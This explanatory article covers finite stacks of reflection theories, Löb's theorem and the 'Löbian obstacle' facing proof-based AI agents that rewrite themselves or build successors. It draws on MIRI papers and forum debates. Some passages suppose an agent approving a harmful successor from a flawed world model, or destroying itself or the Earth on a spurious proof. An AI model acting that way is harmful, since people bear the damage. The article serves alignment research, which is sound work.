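# Finite stacks of theories and bounded numbers of self-modifications

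## Proof, trust and why no theory can vouch for itself

In mathematical logic, a finite stack of theories starts from an ordinary theory, such as the standard theory of arithmetic, and each further theory adds the assumption that everything the one below it proves about numbers is true. Researchers use these stacks in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers. An agent that acts only on what it can prove must prove that its next version will reason correctly before it rewrites itself. The simplest way to make such a proof possible is to give the next version a theory one level lower, so an agent that starts n levels up can approve at most n self-modifications in a row this way. Researchers disagree about how much this limit matters and whether a better construction removes it.

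The limit comes from a theorem that Kurt Gödel announced in 1931 and another that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Both concern what a theory can prove about its own proofs, and researchers applied them to self-modifying machines only much later.

### Proofs that a machine can check

A formal theory is a set of axioms together with rules of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a program must be able to decide whether a given formula is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A program can check such a list line by line without using the meaning of the formulas.

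Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC, the standard theory of sets, come up often. PA has a few axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, plus an axiom of induction for every formula of its language. It therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a mechanical procedure can check whether a given formula is one of them. ZFC is much stronger and is enough for ordinary mathematics.

Checking a proof is mechanical, and a program can list all the theorems of PA by generating every possible proof. But no program can decide, for an arbitrary formula, whether it will ever appear on the list. An agent can therefore be certain that a proof it has found is valid, but if it hasn't found one, it cannot in general tell whether to keep looking.

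Gödel's device for bringing proofs inside arithmetic was to number them. Give each symbol of the language a number, and a little number theory suffices to pack a sequence of numbers into a single one. Formulas are sequences of symbols and proofs are sequences of formulas, so each formula and each proof gets a number of its own. "The number x codes a proof in T of the formula coded by y" is now a statement about two numbers, and a computer can settle it in every case. PA has a formula for that relation and proves the right answer in each instance. Put "there is an x such that" in front, and the result is a formula of arithmetic that expresses "T proves φ". The usual shorthand is a box:

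$$\Box_T\,\varphi \quad\text{means}\quad \text{there is a number that codes a proof of } \varphi \text{ in } T.$$

The subscript is needed because PA can express facts about proofs in ZFC as easily as facts about its own. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* notes that only the code number of φ occurs in $\Box_T\,\varphi$, although the notation makes φ itself look like a part of the formula. The boxed formula says that there is a number coding a proof of φ in T, and nothing in its form guarantees that φ is true when such a number exists.

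If T proves φ, then some particular number codes the proof, and PA can verify that number and conclude $\Box_T\,\varphi$. If T does not prove φ, PA can show for each particular number that it does not code a proof of φ, but may still be unable to prove that no number does.

### Consistent, sound, and proved sound

A theory T is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. In arithmetic the usual contradiction is 0 = 1, so the sentence $\neg\Box_T(0=1)$ expresses the consistency of T. Consistency is a minimal demand, since an inconsistent theory proves every formula.

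A theory is sound if all its theorems about the natural numbers are true. A sound theory is consistent, because 0 = 1 is false, but a consistent theory need not be sound. An exercise in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the standard counterexample, which is PA with the added axiom "PA proves 0 = 1". If PA is consistent, this axiom is false, but the enlarged theory is still consistent, because a contradiction in it would yield a proof in PA of PA's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. An agent that relied on this theory would never derive a contradiction, but it could still go badly wrong. For instance, it could prove that a search through the numbers for one that encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1 will succeed, and then wait forever for the search to end.

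A theory's soundness does not depend on any other theory, but whether it can be proved sound depends on which theory supplies the proof. ZFC proves PA sound, since it proves that the natural numbers form a set and that PA's axioms hold of them. PA would be just as sound if ZFC did not exist. A proof of soundness is also only as trustworthy as the theory that supplies it, since an inconsistent theory proves every theory sound, including itself.

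One would like to write "everything that T′ proves is true" as a single sentence, but by a theorem of Alfred Tarski no formula of arithmetic defines truth for arithmetic. Logicians therefore use a schema, that is, a pattern that yields one axiom for each formula φ(n). Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, write it in essentially this form:

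$$\forall n\,\bigl(\Box_{T'}\,\varphi(\bar n)\rightarrow \varphi(n)\bigr)$$

Here $\bar n$ is the numeral for n, the expression that names n in the language. The schema means that for every number n, if T′ proves that φ holds of n, then φ holds of n. Logicians call this soundness schema for T′ uniform reflection. A theory T trusts T′ when T proves every instance of the schema. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) uses "trust" in the same way for single statements, where one proof system trusts another about φ when it proves "if the other system proves φ, then φ is true".

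### Why a theory cannot trust itself

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if a theory T is consistent and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, then T does not prove its own consistency, $\neg\Box_T(0=1)$. A different theory may still prove that T is consistent, as ZFC does for PA, so the theorem does not make consistency unknowable.

This depends on building the box in the ordinary way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an artificial variant, due to J. Barkley Rosser, in which a proof of φ counts only if no proof of "not φ" has a smaller code number. With that formula in place of the box, a theory can prove a sentence that looks like a statement of its own consistency. But the sentence is nearly empty, because any proof that 0 ≠ 1 disqualifies every proof of 0 = 1 with a larger code number, whether or not the theory contains one.

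That T cannot prove its own soundness schema follows in two lines. Put the contradiction 0 = 1 for φ and T for T′:

1. The schema gives $\Box_T(0=1)\rightarrow 0=1$.
2. T proves that 0 ≠ 1, so T proves $\neg\Box_T(0=1)$, its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem T is inconsistent.

A theory can include its own soundness schema among its axioms. Fallenstein and Soares note that one can construct such an extension of ZFC by a standard technique for self-reference. The resulting theory is inconsistent, since it proves that 0 = 1.

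A natural repair would be to keep the schema and strike out the troublesome instance. Löb's theorem closes this way out. It states that for any sentence A:

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box_T A\rightarrow A,\ \text{ then } T \text{ proves } A.$$

So T can prove "if T proves A, then A is true" only for sentences A that T already proves. If T is consistent, it cannot prove this conditional for any sentence it refutes or leaves undecided. Gödel's theorem is the special case in which A is 0 = 1. Löb was answering a question Leon Henkin raised in 1952, whether T proves a sentence equivalent to its own provability, and he showed that it does.

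Löb's argument assumes very little about proof. Besides a self-referential sentence, it needs only that T can prove "T proves A" whenever it proves A, that provable statements are closed under the rule "from A and 'if A then B', infer B", and that T can prove "if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable". The theorem applies to any kind of reasoning that meets these conditions, and notions other than proof meet them too. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model agents, become inconsistent once one adds reflective sentences to them.

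### An agent that acts only on proofs

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) turned this logic into a problem about machines. Working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, they called their agents "tiling" agents because each approves the construction of a very similar one, like a repeating pattern of tiles. An agent has a goal and a theory T. An action is *fine* if it either reaches the goal or leaves things in a harmless default state. The agent performs an action only when it has found a proof in T that the action is fine. If it finds no proof, it does nothing, which also leaves the default.

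Fallenstein and Soares use a variant that splits the agent into two components. A clever component that nobody fully trusts suggests an action and attaches a proof that the action's expected utility is at least that of a fixed fallback, such as doing nothing. A simple component checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action, and otherwise it takes the fallback. The first component doesn't need to be trustworthy, because the second rejects any suggestion with an invalid proof. Safety depends entirely on the theory T, and anyone who believes that T's theorems are true has reason to believe that the agent does at least as well as the fallback.

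When an agent builds a successor or rewrites its own code, the same rule applies as for any other action. The agent must first prove that building the successor is fine, and that depends on what the successor will do.

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* explains why a parent can't vet a smarter successor by working out each of its decisions in advance and checking them one at a time. If the parent could compute what its successor would do in every situation, it would already know everything the successor was going to work out, and the successor would be no smarter than the parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds better than their own. The agenda compares a military drone with an artificial general. Engineers could use existing verification methods to show that a drone obeys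 given rules of engagement, but a general who runs a whole war is useful precisely for the moves that no one foresaw. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes a licence for a particular action from a general permission to delegate. The parent needs the permission to delegate before the successor has decided anything.

So the parent has to argue in general terms. Suppose the successor follows the same rule of action with a theory T′, and the possible actions are numbered. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove that the successor takes an action b only if T′ proves that b is fine. The parent therefore knows $\Box_{T'}\,\text{fine}(b)$ for any b the successor may choose, but it needs fine(b). Inferring fine(b) from $\Box_{T'}\,\text{fine}(b)$, for all b at once, is an instance of the soundness schema for T′.

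Now let T′ be T, the most natural choice, since the parent already acts on T. If the successor showed the parent a finished proof in T, the parent could check it and accept the conclusion. The difficulty arises only with proofs the parent has not seen. To trust those, it would need to prove in T that whatever T proves fine is fine. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action is fine, including the disastrous ones. In Fallenstein and Soares's variant, the result is that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy available. Asking for this single instance of the schema is therefore no safer than asking for all of them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

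The agent's designers, by contrast, chose T because they believe it is sound, and from that belief they can argue that the agent is safe to build. The agent cannot repeat their argument about a copy of itself, because T does not prove its own soundness. Gödel similarly observed in a 1951 lecture, quoted in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, that anyone who perceives with certainty that some axioms are correct also perceives that they are consistent, and so has an insight that does not follow from the axioms.

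In the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares say that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but they defend proof as the best formal model then available of reasoning in general terms about a smarter successor. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport treat proof-based agents as the historical starting point and study agents that maximise expected utility. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the Löbian obstacle as a bar to fully certifying a successor and aims instead for approximate trust over a bounded horizon. For an agent that acts only on proofs, however, the obstacle is a theorem, so more computing power or a better search for proofs would not remove it.

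Giving the successor a stronger theory does not help either. Suppose that T′ contains all the axioms of T and that T can prove this. Then T can also prove that every theorem of T is a theorem of T′, so if T could prove T′ sound, it could prove itself sound, and it would be inconsistent. The parent must be able to prove the successor's theory sound, which rules out the parent's own theory and every theory that the parent can prove contains it. A parent that reasons in ZFC can still build a successor that reasons in PA.

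## How a finite stack of theories lets an agent change itself

An agent that reasons in ZFC can approve a successor that reasons in PA, but the successor loses most of set theory and cannot use the same argument to approve a copy of itself. With a stack of theories, each successor can reason in a theory only slightly weaker than its predecessor's.

### Building the stack

Start with a base theory $T_0$. Fallenstein and Soares use ZFC, and Fallenstein's earlier work uses PA. Each further theory adds the soundness schema of the one before it:

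$$T_{n+1}\;=\;T_n\;+\;\forall k\,\bigl(\Box_{T_n}\,\varphi(\bar k)\rightarrow\varphi(k)\bigr)\quad\text{for every formula }\varphi(k)$$

Theory $T_1$ trusts $T_0$, $T_2$ trusts $T_1$, and so on. The number $n$ is the level of $T_n$. The new axioms all follow one pattern, so a program can still recognise them, and a proof checker for $T_0$ needs only a small addition to check proofs in $T_7$.

Each level contains all the levels below it, because the construction only adds axioms. If $T_n$ is consistent, the level above it is strictly stronger, because substituting 0 = 1 for φ in the new schema yields the consistency of $T_n$, which $T_n$ cannot prove.

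A theory in the stack also trusts theories more than one level below it. For example, $T_7$ contains $T_4$, and the axioms of $T_4$ include the soundness schema of $T_3$, so $T_7$ trusts $T_3$. Trust is transitive for any theories with a modest amount of arithmetic. Suppose T trusts T′ and T′ trusts T″. Then T′ proves each instance of the soundness schema for T″, and T proves that T′ proves it. Since T trusts T′, T also proves the instance itself. T therefore proves every instance, which means that it trusts T″.

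If the base theory is sound, every level is sound. For a stack over PA, this follows by induction. Suppose all the theorems of $T_n$ are true. Then the soundness schema of $T_n$ is also true, because it amounts to the same claim. So $T_{n+1}$ has only true axioms, and since its rules of proof preserve truth, its theorems are true. This argument works in ZFC, so anyone who accepts ordinary mathematics has reason to accept every level over PA.

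Showing that a stack over ZFC is consistent takes a stronger assumption, because its schemas also cover formulas about sets. Fallenstein and Soares assume that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that the sets built before it form a universe in which all the axioms of ZFC hold. That universe also satisfies every schema in the stack, so one such cardinal is enough to show that all the levels are consistent. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that such a cardinal exists, but logicians usually make the same assumption to show that ZFC itself is consistent.

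If the base theory is sound, so are all the levels, so as far as the logic goes, a long chain of approvals is no riskier than a short one. In the announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky gave this as a reason for studying proofs. If an agent approved each new version by statistical tests, and each approval had an independent 1% chance of being a disastrous mistake, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 7% after seven approvals and 63% after a hundred. With proofs, the risk does not accumulate in this way, because all the approvals are correct if the axioms are true.

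### One approval, from level 7 to level 6

An agent that acts only on proofs in $T_7$ is considering whether to build a successor that has the same goal but acts only on proofs in $T_6$. As before, an action is fine if it reaches the goal or leaves things in the harmless default state. The parent has to prove in $T_7$ that building the successor is fine, and it can do so as follows.

1. The parent reads the successor's code. The code contains a proof checker for $T_6$, and no action gets past it without a valid proof. So $T_7$ proves that for every action b, if the successor takes b, then $\Box_{T_6}\,\text{fine}(\bar b)$.
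2. The soundness schema of $T_6$ is among the axioms of $T_7$. Applied to the formula fine(b), it gives $\forall b\,(\Box_{T_6}\,\text{fine}(\bar b)\rightarrow\text{fine}(b))$.
3. Together these give the conclusion that every action the successor takes is fine.
4. If the successor finds no proof, it does nothing, and the default state remains.
5. In either case the result is the goal or the default, so building the successor is fine, and the parent may go ahead.

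The argument mentions no particular action, so it stays the same if the successor searches for longer or runs on faster hardware.

Only step 2 uses the extra strength of $T_7$. If the successor later considers building a copy of itself, it can still prove the claim about the code in $T_6$, but the argument fails at step 2 because $T_6$ does not contain its own soundness schema. The argument works again if the successor instead considers building a version at level 5.

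In Fallenstein and Soares's model the parent compares expected utilities, and the derivation has a few more parts. The parent's fallback is some fixed action, and the successor has a fallback of its own. Write $P(o)$ for the probability that the successor's next observation is o, $b_o$ for the action it will then choose, and $f_o$ for its fallback action. The model also allows for a probability $p_*$ that something in the environment interferes and the successor does not run as programmed, in which case the expected utility is $u_*$. The parent needs this chain:

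$$\begin{aligned}EU(\text{build})&=p_*u_*+\sum_o P(o)\,EU'(o,b_o)\\&\ge p_*u_*+\sum_o P(o)\,EU'(o,f_o)\\&\ge EU(\text{parent's fallback})\end{aligned}$$

The first line describes what happens if the parent builds the successor. The last line states that the successor's fallback would do at least as well as the parent's. Both are claims about the environment, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that the parent can prove them. The middle line states that the successor never chooses an action worse than its own fallback, and the parent proves this using the soundness schema of $T_6$. The stack therefore lets the parent trust the successor's reasoning. If the agent's description of the world is wrong, the agent can still approve a harmful successor on the basis of a proof that uses that description.

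One use of the schema covers everything that the successor goes on to build. Suppose the action b is "build an agent at level 5". The claim that b is fine is about how things eventually turn out, including whatever the agent at level 5 does and builds. Step 3 covers this action like any other, so the parent need not inspect the design of the agent at level 5, or even consider that there might be one. The agent at level 6 inspects the design when it considers building that agent, using the soundness schema of $T_5$, which is an axiom schema of $T_6$. Each agent therefore examines only its immediate successor, but the guarantee covers all later agents too.

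### A game with a fatal mistake

Benja Fallenstein turned the problem into a game in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, an August 2012 post. The player's opponent is Professor Quirrell from the Harry Potter books. The player starts with a score of one, and Quirrell shows the player the source code of a program. The player can take the winnings and leave, double the score and continue, or self-destruct and lose everything. After each doubling, Quirrell shows a new program, and the program shown in the previous round makes the next decision.

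Quirrell will cause a self-destruction if any accepted program makes it possible. The player should therefore accept only a program that never self-destructs and that accepts only programs with the same property. Fallenstein designed the game to isolate the question of whether a rewrite preserves an agent's values, leaving out whether the new version pursues those values better than the old one.

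Fallenstein defines safety by counting steps. A program p is safe for n steps if no sequence of at most n decisions ends in self-destruction, where p makes the first decision and each program accepts the one that makes the next. A program is safe if it is safe for every n. Counting steps avoids the circularity of defining a safe program as one that never self-destructs and accepts only safe programs. PA can express this definition because programs and finite lists of programs can be coded as numbers.

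Fallenstein then defines a series of players. PA(0) is Peano arithmetic, and PA(n) is the theory n levels above it. The program AI(n) searches the first 3^^^3 theorems of PA(n) for the sentence "p is safe", where p is the program on offer. If it finds the sentence, AI(n) doubles, and otherwise it takes the winnings. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of more than seven trillion 3s, and it matters only because it guarantees that the search ends.

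When Quirrell shows AI(6) to AI(7), AI(7) accepts because PA(7) has a short proof that AI(6) is safe. The code of AI(6) has no instruction to self-destruct, so any line of decisions that starts with AI(6) and ends in self-destruction must pass through some program p that AI(6) accepted. PA(6) must then prove that p is safe, so p is safe by the soundness schema for PA(6). But the rest of the line starts with p and ends in self-destruction, which contradicts the safety of p.

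This proof covers every program p at once, so it needs the version of the schema with a variable. Fallenstein's definition in the post omits the variable. An attempt under the same post to repair a different proof stalled because its axioms did not allow a variable.

AI(7) refuses a copy of itself. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) explains this refusal for a closely related game, in which every program in a line of successors must keep accepting a piece of chocolate. Adapted to Quirrell's game with an unlimited search, the argument is that if PA(7) proved AI(7) safe, it would also prove that any program PA(7) proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, PA(7) would then prove every program safe, including one that always self-destructs.

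The limit of 3^^^3 theorems complicates this slightly. PA(7) can prove that the limited AI(7) is safe by going through the entire search and then proving the safety of each program that AI(7) would accept. But this proof contains a record of the whole search, so it is too long for the search to reach. Fallenstein makes a similar remark about a related program, for which a useful proof of safety must avoid simulating the search.

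Suppose the player accepts AI(3) in the first round, and Quirrell then presents the series in the most favourable order.

| Round | Who decides | Program shown | What the decision relies on | Move | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The player | AI(3) | The player's own belief that PA(3) is sound | Double | 2 |
| 2 | AI(3) | AI(2) | Soundness schema of PA(2) | Double | 4 |
| 3 | AI(2) | AI(1) | Soundness schema of PA(1) | Double | 8 |
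| 4 | AI(1) | AI(0) | Soundness schema of PA(0) | Double | 16 |
| 5 | AI(0) | AI(0) | No schema available | Take winnings | 16 |

AI(0) accepts none of the programs in the series because it relies on plain PA, which has no soundness schema for itself or for any theory above it. If Quirrell skips levels, the game ends sooner. For example, if he shows AI(0) to AI(3) in the second round, AI(3) accepts it, and AI(0) then stops at a score of 4. A player who starts by accepting AI(7) can reach a score of at most 256 with programs from the series, however helpful Quirrell is.

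### What the budget counts

A finite stack of theories limits how many self-modifications can follow one another, but not how many agents can be built. An agent can use the same axiom any number of times, so an agent at level 7 can approve a million successors at level 6 as easily as one. If every agent builds ten successors one level down, an agent at level 7 ends up with ten million descendants at level 0, each seven self-modifications away from it.

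An agent that rewrites itself loses its level, because the higher-level version no longer exists. An agent that builds a separate machine and keeps running stays at its level, but it still cannot justify a plan that depends on its later reasoning at that level being sound. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an action determines both what the agent does in the world and which program it runs afterwards, so leaving the program unchanged is also a choice of successor. Suppose an agent at level 7 postpones a task because it expects to reason well tomorrow and do the right thing then. If tomorrow's version still reasons in $T_7$, today's version would have to prove that $T_7$ is sound to justify the delay, and it cannot.

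An agent can take any number of actions at the same level if it can prove each one acceptable without relying on proofs it has not yet found. It uses up a level when its proof relies on such future proofs, whether a rewritten version of the agent, a separate machine or the same program the next day will find them.

### What an agent at level 0 can still do

An agent's level is like a telomere, the stretch of DNA at the end of a chromosome that shortens as a cell divides. A cell with short telomeres can function normally but has few divisions left. Similarly, an agent at level 0 has no levels left to use but still has its whole base theory, such as PA or ZFC. It can take any action that this theory proves acceptable. It can also approve a successor, as long as the proof that the successor is safe doesn't rely on the claim that everything the agent's own theory proves is true.

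The easiest case is a successor with simple behaviour. PA proves in a few lines that a program which always takes the winnings is safe, so AI(0) will accept it. In the discussion under *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Yudkowsky agreed that, in a wide variety of systems, a parent can trust a child if the parent knows in advance exactly what the child will do in every relevant situation. By the Vingean principle, a parent can't know this in the case that interested Yudkowsky, in which parents build smarter children with more memory and faster processors.

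A successor can also be safe because of the way it is built. One commenter imagined a programming language called "Truly Safe", which has no instruction to self-destruct. Every program in the language first checks whether the program it is offered is also written in Truly Safe, and takes the winnings if it isn't. PA can prove all such programs safe by induction on the length of the line. AI(0) would accept any of them, and a chain of them could go on forever without needing a stronger theory. Fallenstein replied that a player who accepts only such programs will probably turn down whatever Quirrell actually offers, and that the game is meant to be about judging proposals from an unreliable source.

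A third possibility is a program that the agent can prove equivalent to itself. Suppose a program accepts p only if PA proves that p makes the same decision as the program on every input. The program will accept a shorter or faster version of itself, that version will accept another, and no level drops. AI(0) instead requires a proof that p is safe, and proving that p behaves exactly like AI(0) doesn't help while PA has no short proof that AI(0) is safe.

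Fallenstein and Soares's comparison rule is more permissive here. If the fallback is to leave the present program running, an equivalent program leads to the same decisions and expected utility. The base theory can prove, without relying on its own soundness, that the new program does at least as well. The rule would therefore allow a rewrite that replaces a slow calculation with a faster one giving the same answers.

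A successor can count as equivalent to its parent even if the parent could not run it. A commenter on Fallenstein's post described a version of the game in which the time limit grows each round and each program arrives encrypted. Decryption takes longer each round, so the first program could work out the relevant decisions of at most a few of its successors. The equivalence rule still works if one adds a decryption step. This weakens Yudkowsky's point about successors that are no smarter than their parents, since the later programs handle problems that the first could not.

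Yudkowsky had a different objection, that a rule about equivalence would apply when an agent replaces its own code but not when it builds a copy of itself from transistors elsewhere in its environment. The agent would therefore trust a program in one place and distrust the same program in another. A commenter on *AI reflection problem*, a post summarising an earlier talk by Yudkowsky, found the same asymmetry in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself when it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Because the machine compares its new code directly with the old, it avoids some of the difficulties that come from Löb's theorem, but only for changes made through its self-improvement module. Fallenstein added that an agent looking for something better than itself would be limited if it required its successor never to do anything the agent would not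 have done.

If the base theory is PA, an agent at level 0 could still hand over to an agent that reasons in a fragment of PA with finitely many axioms, because PA proves the soundness schema of each such fragment. Each of these handovers gives up part of the arithmetic that the stack was supposed to keep intact.

### Where the idea came from

The question predates the game. In a talk at the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Yudkowsky asked how an AI could prove things about its own proofs and modify itself on that basis without losing some of its capacity for further modification. Commenters on *AI reflection problem* traced the question to discussions on the SL4 mailing list about seven years before the talk.

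Fallenstein's posts start from Yudkowsky's talk on open problems in "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for AI that is safe and beneficial to people. According to Fallenstein, Yudkowsky explained in the talk why using PA(n) for some large n does not solve the problem. Fallenstein wanted a precise setting in which this finite stack fails, to test an idea for avoiding the countdown with an unspecified constant K. A commenter found an error in the first proof for that idea, and Fallenstein posted a new attempt within days.

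Yudkowsky and Herreshoff developed their treatment at MIRI workshops in November 2012 (with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano) and April 2013, and released a draft in June 2013. In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares illustrated the construction with $T_7$ and $T_6$, and described it as a partial solution that might lead to something better.

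## The case that a large enough budget is good enough

Seven self-modifications are few, but designers could just as easily start their agent at level 10^100 and not worry about running out. Nobody defended this plan outright in the discussions under *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* or *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Two of the arguments for it are therefore the best available ones, not anyone's stated view. They are that a huge level requires almost nothing extra and that the agent never loses its ordinary mathematics. Commenters came closer to arguing that an agent could bundle its edits or would seldom need this kind of trust, but they were mostly questioning whether the research was worth doing.

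### A huge level costs almost nothing

The same proof checker can work for an agent at any level, because the soundness schemas differ only in the number of the theory they mention. The checker takes the level n as an input and accepts the axioms of the base theory, together with the soundness schema of every theory $T_m$ with $m<n$. An agent at level 10^100 therefore doesn't need 10^100 separate sets of axioms in its code, and the designers can move an agent from level 7 to level 10^100 by changing one stored number.

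The notation for that number matters. Logicians usually write numerals by counting, so that 3 is SSS0, where S means "the successor of", and *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* uses numerals of this kind. In that notation 10^100 has more symbols than the observable universe has atoms. But PA can also express binary numerals, by doubling and adding one, and then the number of digits is

$$\lfloor \log_2 10^{100}\rfloor+1=\lfloor 332.19\rfloor+1=333.$$

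Each further digit doubles the budget.

The proof behind each approval hardly changes with a larger budget. A parent at level 10^100 goes through the same steps as a parent at level 7. The proof mentions the level a fixed number of times, and each mention of 10^100 takes 333 binary digits. The parent must also verify that 10^100 − 1 is less than 10^100, which is a short calculation. The length of the proof therefore grows with the number of digits in the level, not with the level itself.

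How long such a budget would last depends on how often the agent uses up a level, and relying on its own later reasoning also uses one up. As an extreme case, suppose the agent uses one level every Planck time, about 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, which is roughly the shortest interval that has any meaning in present physics. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds.

$$10^{100}\times 5.4\times10^{-44}\ \text{s}=5.4\times10^{56}\ \text{s}$$

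$$\frac{5.4\times10^{56}\ \text{s}}{3.16\times10^{7}\ \text{s per year}}\approx1.7\times10^{49}\ \text{years}$$

The budget would last more than 10^39 times the current age of the universe, which is about 1.4 × 10^10 years. A larger budget is also easy to specify, since a level of 10^1000 can be written in 3,322 binary digits. Trusting the higher level requires no further assumptions, at least for a stack over PA, because the induction that shows level 7 to be sound covers every other level.

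The hardware would fail before a large enough budget of self-modifications ran out. In *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser 2013), an interview for MIRI, Fallenstein points out that a proof describes a program on an ideal computer, while a cosmic ray can always hit a transistor in a real one. If such failures are independent, a 99% chance of getting through 10^100 steps without one requires a risk below about 10^-102 per step, and nobody knows how to build a machine that reliable.

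So a large enough n solves the problem of the number of steps, but the restriction on each step remains. An agent at level 10^100 refuses a copy of itself for the same reason that AI(7) does, and every successor it approves through the stack must have a weaker theory than its own.

### What the agent keeps to the end

An agent that spends its whole budget in a stack over ZFC still has ZFC, so it never loses ordinary mathematics.

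It can keep more than that. Suppose an agent at level n has proved a sentence A with the help of a soundness schema that its successor will lack. It can give the successor the theory $T_{n-1}$ with A as an extra axiom, and still trust the result:

1. If $T_{n-1}$ with A proves φ(k), then $T_{n-1}$ alone proves "if A, then φ(k)".
2. The agent trusts $T_{n-1}$, so it can conclude that if A holds, φ(k) holds.
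3. The agent has already proved A, so φ(k) holds.

The successor can pass A on by the same argument, and so on down to level 0, so no agent in the chain has to forget a theorem.

The agent can't hand down the whole soundness schema for $T_{n-1}$ in this way, because the successor would then have $T_n$ again. The successor keeps ordinary mathematics and past discoveries, but it can't prove some theorems that the parent could have proved and hadn't yet. An agent that expects to make many discoveries that need a higher level therefore has a reason to care about losing levels, even if it won't run out of them for 10^49 years.

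### Many edits under one approval

Each approval uses up one level, however much the successor differs from its parent. An agent can draft a successor, revise the draft a million times and approve only the last version. The earlier drafts never run, so the agent never has to trust them. Some edits use no levels, such as the provably equivalent rewrites that Wei Dai discussed in a comment on *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*.

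Jonah Sinick, a mathematician, doubted that a long sequence of very similar agents was a good model of how real AI systems would change themselves. In a comment on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Sinick expected an AI to rebuild a whole module at once. Someone who wanted longer arms could graft on slivers of tissue one after another, or grow a pair of long arms in a laboratory and swap them in. Sinick thought an AI was much more likely to do something like the second.

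Yudkowsky replied that some changes would be large, but that many of the gains might come from small ones. He wanted a verification method regular enough that, after a small local change, the agent would have to recheck only a small part of the proof. In his view, any extra overhead on small changes leaves the agent less free to improve itself.

When improvements build on each other, saving them up for a single approval also slows the agent down, because it does all the work in between with its old, slower mind. Another commenter in the same discussion imagined a person who invents a better stimulant while on caffeine, then uses that stimulant to invent an even better one.

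Bundling also matters much less when a high starting level takes only a few digits to write. Suppose an agent wants to make a billion edits. If it groups them in batches of a thousand, it needs a million levels instead of a billion, and its starting level shrinks from 30 binary digits to 20. Saving ten digits isn't worth slower improvement. Bundling is useful mainly to an agent that started at a low level and has only a few levels left.

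### Would an agent make a billion self-modifications?

Yudkowsky said the research aimed to let an AI make a billion successive self-modifications without a significant independent chance of critical failure at each one. Sinick asked why an AI would need billions when humans get by without them. Yudkowsky argued that people have never made billions of sequential changes to themselves, so their example is no evidence that human-quality reasoning would survive the process.

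Another commenter argued that humans prove that human-level intelligence doesn't require billions of self-modifications, and that nobody knows whether a higher level does. Someone else answered that human intelligence did take billions of sequential modifications, made by evolution. This second commenter added that programmers almost never get software right the first time, and that once an AI is much smarter than its programmers, it will have to make the corrections itself.

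The appeal to evolution is weak, because the number of steps a blind search took is very little evidence of how many a designer would need. Fallenstein even made a remark to Muehlhauser that points the other way. Comparing the small changes people make to themselves with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, Fallenstein described evolution's work on the human brain over the last five million years as a relatively small number of tweaks. If a small number of tweaks can do that much, an agent might improve a great deal on a small budget. Fallenstein instead concluded that a self-improving AI would probably change its design far more fundamentally than evolution changed ours.

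Part of the disagreement was about what counts as self-modification. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, pointed out that nearly any form of learning is a kind of self-modification, and that existing programs do it all the time. Yudkowsky meant only an agent deliberately editing its own low-level algorithms. Nick Beckstead doubted that even most of those edits would raise the problem. He thought an agent could adopt faster computers, better data compression or better search algorithms without difficulty, and that Löb's theorem would matter only if the agent wanted to show that one set of basic standards for belief was better than another.

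Beckstead draws the line in the wrong place for an agent that acts only on proofs. A successor with a better search algorithm will find proofs that its parent has not seen, so the parent needs the soundness schema even though the standards of proof have not changed.

Wei Dai went further in the same discussion and suggested that the difficulty has little to do with self-modification. An agent that trusts only proofs has trouble deciding not to destroy itself immediately. It may be able to blow up the Earth next year, and because it can't prove its own theory consistent, it can't prove that it won't then find a "proof" that doing so is best. Another participant offered a simpler test case, an agent offered $10 to kill itself.

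These examples suggest that a small budget may not be enough even if rewrites are rare, because an agent also uses up levels on its own later reasoning. A budget of 10^100 is still large enough, since it has room for every moment of the agent's existence. If Sinick and Yudkowsky disagreed by a factor of a billion about the number of self-modifications, the larger number would take only about 30 more binary digits to write down.

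### Whether the approvals have to be proofs

An agent would also use up fewer levels if it could approve some changes without proof. Fallenstein told Muehlhauser that for an AI's goals to survive billions of rewrites, each rewrite must carry a very low risk of changing them. A risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough for a 99% chance of success, and formal proof is the only known way to be that confident about how an AI will behave in situations nobody can test.

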